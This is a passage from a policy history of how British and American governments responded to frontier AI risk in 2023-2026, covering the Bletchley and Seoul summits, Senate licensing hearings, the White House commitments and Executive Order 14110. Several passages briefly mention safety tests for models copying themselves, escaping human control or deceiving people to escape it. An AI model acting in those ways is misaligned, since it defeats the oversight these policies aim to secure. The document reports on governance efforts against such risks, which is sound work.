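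Sunak's position on legislation had barely changed since the white paper, in which Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, warned against "rushing to legislate too early". Sunak had sounded more open to rules on 7 June, when he told Sky News that "guardrails are important and regulation is important", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). But by October the guardrails were tests that companies would agree to, and he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

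Sunak gave a good argument for testing inside government. Only the companies developing AI were then checking its safety, and he did not think they should be left "marking their own homework". Governments also knew things about national security that companies did not. But someone who accepts this argument might well want inspectors with legal powers, since a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse a voluntary test.

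### Who persuaded Sunak?

The extinction statement came too late to have influenced what Downing Street wrote on 24 May. The pause letter had been in the news for two months by then, so it may have contributed. But Sunak did not mention it in the June announcement or the October speech, and he never took up its central demand.

The extinction statement clearly affected how Sunak justified his policy, and he was most struck by who had signed it. On 7 June he told Sky News that "the creators themselves" had compared the risks to nuclear war and pandemics. In October he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warned of such dangers. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the statement, and all three had talked to him about existential threats the week before it came out. Because he was hearing the same warning from the same people in private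 and in public, it makes little sense to treat the statement and the companies' access to him as separate influences.

Some of the private warnings may have started much earlier. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a *New Statesman* investigation, reports that Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, went to see Simon Case, the head of the civil service. De Zoete told him that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had visited the White House and admitted that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. He then arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing fake voice recording. Hassabis briefed the prime minister that year on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and Geoffrey Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence soon after ChatGPT came out.

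Dunn interviewed dozens of people, most of them anonymously and about three years after these events. He does not date the meetings precisely enough to show that they all came before the pause letter. Even so, officials had reason to worry about frontier AI without reading any open letter, because the people building it were telling them about it directly.

Critics at the time suspected that the effective altruism movement had also influenced the government. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many of its members had come to see extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. By September 2023 several people with ties to it were advising the government or working with it. Three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had funding from donors linked to the movement. One was the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction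 statement Hogarth had cited in June when he asked researchers to join him. Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on the taskforce and helped prepare the summit, had urged attendees at an effective altruism conference in London that month to consider jobs or secondments in government.

The government denied that the movement had influenced its AI policy, and said that Clifford was not a core member. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, feared that ministers were neglecting bias, loss of privacy and other harms that AI was already causing. Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, doubted that his side had become any better at lobbying. He said that such groups had petitioned the government for years, and that it was the world that had changed. The specialists had their proposals ready long before politicians were interested,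 as the Multiple Streams Framework would predict.

The advisers probably had a good deal of influence over whom the taskforce hired and what it studied, but much less over legislation. That summer two think tanks with ties to the movement published a paper on regulating frontier models, written with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper explored requiring developers to obtain a licence for the most powerful models, and one of the think tanks presented it to the prime minister's AI advisers. Ministers went on to use the word "frontier" widely but did not propose licences.

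Sunak also wanted Britain to have influence in AI. In the June press release, officials claimed that leaving the EU allowed the country to act faster, and that Britain ranked third in AI behind the United States and China. LBC noted the risk that the United States and the EU would discuss AI rules without Britain. Dunn argues that after Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014, it had no comparable company of its own and could only hope to bring the others together. A summit suited a government in that position. It also carried far less risk for ministers than a law, which might have driven away the investment they announced in the same press release.

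Ministers had also seen the release of ChatGPT, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called a "Sputnik moment for humanity", a surprise as great as the Soviet satellite in 1957.

The letters did not influence the decision to create a taskforce, which ministers had announced by 13 March. The taskforce's turn towards safety in May and June owes more to the company heads and to advisers such as Hogarth and Clifford, though the extinction statement made the change easier to defend. The statement most plausibly contributed to the summit, since officials cited it in the announcement and Sunak quoted it before the opening. But the announcement came only eight days after the statement. Officials are unlikely to have thought of an international summit, got Downing Street's approval and lined up quotations from Hassabis and Amodei in that time, so the planning had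 probably begun already.

### What Bletchley and Seoul produced

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its main diplomatic result was the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU joined, including China and the United States. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, through deliberate misuse or a failure to control them, but did not mention extinction. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which was the language of Britain's white paper.

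Getting the American and Chinese governments to accept one description of these risks was an achievement. The signatories promised to study the risks, develop their own policies and meet again, while "recognising our approaches may differ", but they set no limits on what companies could build and no penalty for countries that did nothing.

Companies made more specific promises. Paul Scully, the technology minister, told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the companies attending had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Some also promised to let AISI test models before release. Scully added that seven companies had published their safety policies at Britain's request. Meta was one of them, although its leaders had not signed the extinction statement. Dunn reports that Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's lobbying, had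 complained to the government that its focus on safety was putting people off AI. The government's request seems to have achieved something, at least with Meta, that the open letters had not.

Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both letters, was commissioned to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. Ministers also made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* dates the launch to 2 November, the second day of the summit. As the Center for AI Safety noted, AISI is not a regulator and does not make government policy. It had no legal power to demand a model from a company or stop a release. If a company stopped cooperating, AISI could complain, but the company would not have broken the law.

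Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu. On the UK government's summit page, *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), ministers called the commitments a "historic first". Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

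As written, this promise is stronger than any made at Bletchley, and in some circumstances it would require a company to pause. But although Sunak had objected to companies assessing themselves, each company chose its own thresholds, with some outside advice, and then decided whether its own model had crossed them. No government could fine a company for breaking the promise. When a group of British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of doing so in 2025, they had to make their case in an open letter.

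### The bill that Labour promised

Sunak's ministers became a little more willing to legislate before they lost office. Donelan's foreword to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, published in February 2024, described the approach she had wanted in the white paper as "pro-innovation and pro-safety", though the white paper's title mentioned only innovation. Ministers now accepted that every country would eventually need AI laws, once governments understood the risks better, but they did not say when Britain would reach that point.

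Labour had sounded keener on regulation. In early June 2023 Lucy Powell, then the party's spokeswoman on culture, attacked ministers' "laissez-faire" attitude and suggested licences for AI developers, LBC reported. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election was narrower, promising binding regulation of only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The party won a large majority. Two weeks after the election, the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation" for these developers, but it did not name a bill.

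In November 2024 Hassabis spoke to the cabinet of the new prime minister, Keir Starmer. According to Dunn, he described AI as a way to improve public services and the economy, whereas the year before he had briefed Sunak on whether it might threaten humanity. Starmer told his colleagues to be optimistic. Case, who was there, remembers that ministers were really enthusiastic, after a few months of finding out how difficult governing was. The Tony Blair Institute had estimated that AI could save the government £37 billion a year, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, later spoke of a £45 billion "jackpot". Clifford, who had advised Sunak, was now advising Starmer.

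Hassabis had always said that AI offered great benefits as well as serious risks, so he could give both briefings without changing his mind. Starmer's ministers needed money and growth, so they had good reason to pay more attention to the benefits. Private access to company heads may have helped to make Sunak worry about AI in 2023 and Starmer's cabinet enthusiastic about it in 2024.

The promised bill was delayed, and by mid-2025 ministers were discussing a broader one that might also cover copyright and would have to wait for a later session of Parliament. In February 2025 they had renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Sunak had promised in 2023 that it would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. It continued testing for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute,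 now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, but it still has no power over the companies it studies.

Dunn's interviews suggest several reasons for the delay. Ministers feared that American technology companies would take their data centres elsewhere. A Downing Street adviser thought Britain had little choice but to work more closely with the United States, where Donald Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025. A lobbyist for a large technology company guessed that only about 30 parliamentarians really understood AI, and told Dunn that meaningful regulation was a long way off. The lobbyist had an interest in believing this, but the bill's history so far supports the prediction.

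ControlAI, a British campaign group, tried to change this by approaching members of Parliament one at a time. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had in 2023 called effective altruism's ties to AI companies a "real regulatory capture story". ControlAI asked MPs and peers to sign a statement that repeated the extinction warning and called on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed.

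That is a lot of politicians for a campaign on a technical subject, although it is well under a tenth of the members of the two Houses, and the campaign has not yet won over ministers. Asking for what Labour's manifesto already proposed is a sensible strategy, because the government will find that harder to dismiss. But if ministers did bring in a bill, the campaign's influence would be difficult to measure, since the bill would resemble the manifesto whether or not ControlAI had existed.

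The government's 7 September 2026 update on its AI work listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers had rejected a new regulator in the March 2023 white paper. The committee based its case on severe risks to human rights, which involve many more organisations than the few companies covered by Labour's manifesto. Ministers could therefore address many of its concerns by regulating how employers, police forces and public services use AI, while leaving the training of frontier models to voluntary commitments.

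## The US Senate hearings and forums of 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that could license the most powerful AI models. Senators from both parties liked the idea, and by September two of them had put it at the top of a plan for legislation. They never introduced a licensing bill. In September 2025 they introduced a narrower bill on testing frontier models, which went to a committee neither of them chaired and has not become law.

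### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He opened the hearing with a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. In his own opening statement, before anyone testified, he said companies should test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and pay for the harm they caused. He also wanted to restrict or ban the most dangerous uses, but he did not mention licences or a new agency. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published that day, contains the statement and the rest of the hearing.

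When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded two or three specific reforms in plain English, Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping. Independent experts would audit the results. He wanted lighter rules for small companies and open-source developers.

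Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, companies would assess their systems' effects on people, and people would be told when they were dealing with a chatbot. She thought existing regulators could handle most of this. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, wanted a safety review before any system reached a hundred million people, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. He also asked for a cabinet-level body to monitor products after release and recall them if necessary, more money for safety research, and eventually an international agency.

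Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the strongest supporter of licensing. He pointed out that nobody could build a nuclear power station without a licence, and he wanted an agency that could put a careless AI company out of business. When Montgomery said she did not think a new agency was needed, he said he could not understand how she could say that about what might be the most transformative technology ever. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said that Congress absolutely had to have an agency. The law firm Pillsbury also counted the Democrats Dick Durbin and Cory Booker among the supporters. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before, so he did not get the idea from Altman. Graham was also working on regulating large technology platforms, and that July he and Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to license the biggest of them.

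Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover so many uses. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that even if Congress created ten new agencies, the companies would "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientists.

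Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually ended up controlled by the industries they regulated. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Marcus replied that a lawsuit could take a decade. A press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), promoted the right to sue and did not mention the proposed agency.

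### What the witnesses left vague

Nobody settled which models would need a licence. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define the scope of a law, Altman said the easiest method was a compute threshold, which would apply the rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. He said the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the scope by what a model could do, and when Ossoff pressed him, he suggested covering models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

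The first of these would have been hard to apply. Marcus had just told the senators about early research in which chatbots changed their users' opinions, so GPT-4 might already have qualified. But Altman told Hirono that he did not want licences for what models could do in 2023. He was thinking of systems approaching artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time to arrive. On that reading, his proposal would not have required OpenAI to get a licence for any product it was then selling.

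It was also unclear when a company would need permission. Altman's opening statement covered both developing and releasing a model, but the tests he described to Kennedy came before release. The timing matters for extinction risk because a dangerous model could cause harm, or be stolen, while its developer was still testing it.

The senators spent little time on that risk. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman still had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, although he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement two weeks later.

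Near the end, Hawley asked whether the witnesses supported the letter's six-month pause. Altman thought the letter's approach was wrong and preferred audits and safety standards to a fixed pause. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Marcus said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems, but he did not defend a pause in training. He said he would rather stop companies from releasing systems to enormous numbers of people without a safety review. Blumenthal warned that foreign adversaries would not pause, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race."

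### The hearing of 25 July

By the July hearing, ten weeks later, Blumenthal had changed his mind about an agency. Hendrix's transcript quotes him as having "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency". He said it should also research how to stop an AI system that escapes human control. He listed a licensing regime for high-risk AI development among the ideas on which he saw agreement between the parties. He also spoke of extinction, and noted that many more experts than the day's three witnesses had mentioned it. He did not name the Center for AI Safety's statement, but it had come out between the two hearings and is the obvious explanation for that remark.

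Blumenthal spoke before the witnesses did, but he had already read their written testimony. Dario Amodei of Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons. His company had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI tools could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to make such weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He thought that within two or three years they might supply all of it. He wanted new models to pass tests by outside experts before release. He also wanted tighter control over the supply of chips and more public funding for measuring what models could do, because he said regulation without good measurements would be a rubber stamp.

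Yoshua Bengio asked for licences and for restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. He also suggested that governments stop companies from publishing their largest models for anyone to modify. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but did not explain how he arrived at the figure. Stuart Russell supported testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body. He also wanted developers to recall models that broke the rules, and to install a switch that would shut a system down if it copied itself or broke into other computers. He told a senator that the industry was not mature enough to regulate itself.

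In *The Future is Here* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring counted this as the Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of the year and wrote of "bipartisan unanimity" on the need to regulate. The senators were less confident. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, feared that they would slip into partisanship and inaction if they did not act soon. Hawley complained that in his time in the Senate there had been a lot of talk about big technology companies but "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote on a serious bill.

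Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced one bill on AI by then. It would have made clear that generative AI was not protected by Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected.

### From framework to bill

In early September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page outline for a wider law. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To keep the licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before release, control the quality of their data and report serious incidents. The body could audit them, and state attorneys general might share in enforcement.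 People harmed by AI could sue. The senators also wanted export controls to keep advanced technology from rival countries, labels on AI-generated content, and protection for children.

The outline looks like a bargain in which Blumenthal got an agency and Hawley, who distrusted agencies, got the right to sue if this one failed. It went further than Altman's proposal by giving GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. But it was not a bill, and it did not set the size of the oversight body's staff, the criteria for failing a test, or the penalty for training a model without permission.

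They presented the outline at a third hearing, on 12 September. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed both the licences and the agency. In his written testimony, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called the outline "a strong and positive step". William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, was less enthusiastic. He could accept stricter licensing in high-risk sectors where necessary, but he dismissed uncontrollable general intelligence as "science fiction, not reality". He also said that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. The Future of Life Institute had assumed the opposite in its plan for monitoring computation, and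 Nvidia had an interest in avoiding such controls on its chips.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, warned the senators against settling for half-measures such as transparency and ethics principles. Kennedy predicted that Congress would take baby steps, but it took none on licensing. By the end of 2024, there was still no bill based on the outline.

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. Altman had told another Senate committee that May that he now opposed requiring government approval before release. The new bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already had experience of nuclear secrets, for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It did not include licences or an independent agency. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models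 on request, including the underlying code and training data. Any company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would look for signs that a model could escape control or help an adversary build weapons, and would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

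The bill would set a binding rule, in some ways tougher than the 2023 outline because it named a threshold and a penalty. Companies would have to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but they would not have to pass them. If the department found something alarming, it would have to rely on other laws, or on Congress, to stop the release. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired.

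### Schumer's forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" instead of building on Blumenthal and Hawley's work. He thought that hearings would be too slow and that most senators knew too little about AI to write laws on it. Three colleagues organised the forums with him: the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. The first took place the day after the September hearing (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg attended, along with union leaders, researchers and civil-rights campaigners. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands.

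Between September and December, more than 150 people took part in the forums, which covered jobs, elections, copyright, national security and other subjects. The eighth forum was about doomsday scenarios. Reporters could not attend, but Schumer's office published written statements from the participants.

Hawley refused to attend the first forum, which he compared to a cocktail party for the big technology companies. Warren objected that billionaires were talking to senators in private. Schumer could reply that senators ask better questions when they are not performing for cameras, and that the later guest lists were broader than the first. Those are reasonable arguments if the forums were meant to teach senators about AI. But the forums' influence is much harder to trace than that of Altman's public testimony in May, which left an exact record of his requests that anyone could compare with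 the senators' later proposals. Outsiders could not make that comparison for the forum discussions.

Schumer's group published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024, nearly a year after Altman's testimony. Its most specific proposal was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year. On most other subjects, the four senators encouraged the relevant committees to consider legislation. They wanted committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, a question on which Amodei, Bengio and Russell had already given their views publicly. The senators did not recommend a licensing regime or a new regulator.

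Critics in civil society had expected more from a year's work. A coalition that included the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, issued a rival "shadow report", complaining that Schumer's group had promised industry large sums of public money and offered the public little protection from harms such as discrimination, surveillance and job loss. People worried about extinction were also disappointed, because the roadmap gave frontier developers no new duties. Schumer said he would bring up bills as committees finished them rather than wait for one comprehensive law. This was a sensible way to pass uncontroversial measures, but it left the hardest questions with committees that had not agreed on them in the previous year.

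### Did industry set the terms?

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) argues instead that the results were weak because the technology industry had shaped what senators thought was possible, leading them to rule out stronger measures before they started drafting.

Leach analysed the six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held under the title "Oversight of AI", which included about 15 hours of testimony. The first three took place in 2023. The later three covered journalism, election deepfakes and, in September 2024, testimony from former insiders at AI companies. She first made a table of the witnesses and the interests they represented. She then marked passages of testimony, usually about three lines long, grouped them into themes, and took notes on the beliefs about AI that participants shared. She looked in particular for beliefs that rested on older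 ideas of technological progress or on the industry's own account of the public interest.

She found three. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman had told the senators that AI systems could not yet cure cancer, but by July Blumenthal was listing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. The second was that AI was inevitable. Dally and Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle, and in July Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". The third was that America had to stay ahead of China and build AI that reflected American values.

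These quotations show that senators and executives talked in similar ways. It is harder to tell from Leach's study how dominant the three beliefs were, because she doesn't report how often each came up or whether a second reader checked her analysis. The industry was also less dominant among the witnesses than she suggests. She writes that they "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and at one point puts its share at ten of sixteen. Her appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom eight came from technology companies, including three who ran small firms that dealt with deepfakes. Leach also assigns Marcus, Bengio and the researcher Margaret Mitchell partly to the industry, which brings the total to eleven. But Marcus and Bengio had both signed the pause letter, so it is odd to count them as representing the companies.

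The licensing proposal is the best test of her argument, though she says little about it. Altman clearly influenced Blumenthal. The senator did not mention licences in his opening statement in May, heard Altman propose them that morning, and put them first in his September outline. The outline's independent audits and pre-release tests also resemble what Altman asked for. Blumenthal openly acknowledged the industry's role, saying in his office's press release *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that executives and experts "will help us shape legislation".

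The licensing proposal, however, does not fit Leach's claim that Altman and Blumenthal were unwilling to consider rules that might slow development or limit the companies' power. An agency that can revoke a company's licence has a great deal of power over it. Blumenthal and Hawley also applied licensing to GPT-4, which Altman had wanted to exempt, and provided for lawsuits, which he had not requested. Companies disagreed about licences too, with Microsoft backing them and IBM opposing them.

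Licensing might have suited the largest companies, which could afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up could not. At the May hearing, Altman warned against rules that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. Marcus agreed, adding that weak regulation might do nothing except keep small competitors out. But the proposal with the clearest link to a leading AI company failed, which suggests that persuading senators was not enough to produce a law. Leach's case would be much stronger if senators had passed a weak licensing law written around OpenAI's preferences.

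She is more persuasive about the pause. Bengio, Russell and Marcus had all signed a letter asking for one, but none of them made it a main demand in his opening statement, and the senators treated it as impossible. Still, the senators had reasons that did not come from Altman or other technology executives. Blumenthal sat on the Armed Services Committee and had attended classified briefings on the threat from China and other adversaries. Booker pointed out that nobody had the authority to enforce a pause.

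### Why attention did not become law

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, counted more than 150 AI bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. Congress did add some AI provisions to its annual defence bills, but they mostly covered the armed forces' own use of the technology. None required frontier developers to test their models or get a licence.

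One obstacle to a licensing law was that no Senate committee was in charge of AI. Blumenthal's subcommittee could hold hearings on it, but a bill creating a technology regulator would normally go to the Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said in May that Commerce and Judiciary would have to decide between them how to proceed on privacy. Klobuchar was writing bills on elections in the Rules Committee, which she chaired, and the Homeland Security Committee held its own AI hearing on the same day as Altman's. Senators could therefore each work on the small part of the problem that worried them, but a licensing law needed one group to take responsibility for all of it.

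Both parties thought AI was important, but there was no agreement on what government should do. Graham wanted an agency, Hawley wanted lawsuits, and Cruz and many other Republicans thought new rules would help China. In December 2024, a bipartisan task force in the Republican-controlled House recommended an incremental approach and preferred to rely on existing regulators, much as Montgomery had argued. The House would probably have ignored a licensing bill even if the Senate had passed one.

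Because of the filibuster, Schumer's 51-seat majority needed at least nine Republicans to pass a contested bill, and a vote would have taken days of floor time that he also needed for judges and spending bills. Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their licensing plan into a bill, so the filibuster could at most have discouraged them from writing one.

The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to about 450 in 2023, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics. Many of them wanted subsidies, copyright protection or contracts, and some wanted stricter rules, so the total does not measure opposition to licensing. IBM publicly urged Congress not to adopt a licensing regime, and investors and open-source developers also objected. Blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one, because a company needs to win over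 only a committee chairman, a party leader or 41 senators. That may be why Microsoft's support for licences mattered less than it seemed to at the September hearing.

Congress also had no deadline for regulating AI, and nothing would stop working if it failed to do so. By contrast, it has to pass spending bills to keep the government open, and it has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so members often attach smaller measures to those bills. In 2024 the Rules Committee approved Klobuchar's bills against deceptive election deepfakes, and the Commerce Committee approved one to give the new federal AI safety institute a basis in law. These bills had more support than proposals for licences, but they expired in January 2025, when that Congress ended without a full Senate vote on any of them.

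## The White House commitments and executive order of 2023

While senators were still holding hearings, the Biden administration persuaded fifteen AI companies to make public promises about safety. On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to tell the government how they were training and testing them. Neither step required a vote in Congress, so the next president could reverse them without one, and Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he took office.

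### A meeting and a list of promises

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Harris and nine senior officials met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House (2023), they discussed how the companies could be more open about their systems, and how to check that those systems were safe and protect them from attackers. Biden stopped by and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", as Beaver County Radio's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023) reports. The official summary listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values but, unlike Downing Street's statement later that month, did not mention extinction or existential threats.

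The executives were told to return in a month with ideas for rules. The office of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led Biden's AI strategy, then worked with the companies on a document they might accept, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile of Reed. On 21 July Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to the document.

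The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The most important was to have people, including outside experts, attack new models to find their weaknesses ("red-teaming"). They would check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it could copy itself. The companies also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model), to share information about dangers, to reward outsiders who found flaws and to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. They would publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, and research bias and privacy. They also promised to build AI systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change, which they probably already wanted to do.

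Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, so OpenAI could go on selling GPT-4 without doing any of the new tests on it. Biden said in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the companies would make the results of their risk assessments public, but the text let them withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Claims Journal (2023) pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The companies also had not agreed to stop training or cancel a release if a model did badly in a test.

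Some critics called the promises toothless, and officials replied that this was all they could get in a month. Eight more companies made commitments on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" and confirmed that Biden's staff were working on an executive order.

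### What the order required

Executive Order 14110 ran to 111 pages and covered subjects ranging from housing discrimination to visas for AI researchers. Most of it was instructions to federal agencies. Section 4.2 contained the main requirement for frontier developers (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

The administration relied on the Defense Production Act to bind private companies. This Korean War law gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Companies that wilfully refuse can be fined, and their staff can go to prison. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to use the Act within 90 days to make AI developers report to the government, which made part of the companies' July commitments binding.

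The rule applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping a beginner make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or deceiving people to escape human control. Because developers often cannot tell before training what a model will be able to do, the rule used a compute threshold until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models and 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

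A company above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and weights from theft or tampering. It also had to submit the results of its red-team tests and explain what it had done about any problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events and self-replication. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

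Two hypothetical models show how the threshold worked. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. Its developer would have had nothing to report, even if the finished model could provide dangerous information about viruses. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is above the threshold. Its developer would have had to start reporting when it planned the training.

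The order's threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would train the larger model in two weeks, but real clusters are much slower than their theoretical maximum. The officials evidently wanted to know about any site where a company could do such a training run within a few months.

The order required companies to report their test results but did not require them to pass the tests. If the trillion-parameter model gave good advice on making a pathogen, its developer could report this to the Commerce Department and release the model the next day without breaking the reporting rule. This was less strict than the licensing that Altman had proposed to the Senate. The order still gave officials information that companies had previously been free to withhold, and that officials would have needed to run any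 licensing system.

### What moved the White House

The Future of Life Institute listed emergency meetings at the White House among the results of its pause letter. Parts of the 2023 executive order resemble the institute's April 2023 policy paper, in which it recommended that governments monitor large data centres and that cloud companies check their customers. But the order's cloud rules, which concerned foreign customers, built on an executive order Trump had signed on 19 January 2021. Interest in computing power also predated the letter.

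The officials who cared most about computing power were interested in it before the open letters of 2023. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, told ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* in late 2025 that he became convinced of AI's importance between about 2018 and 2020. Researchers, including Amodei, had shown by then that models improved predictably as developers used more computation. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the United States should focus less on data and more on computing power, and in 2021 and 2022 he and a few colleagues worked on restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He has since advised Anthropic and other AI companies, and he talked to ChinaTalk mostly about chips rather than the reporting rule. Still, the article and the export controls are public and came before ChatGPT, so they support his account of an early interest.

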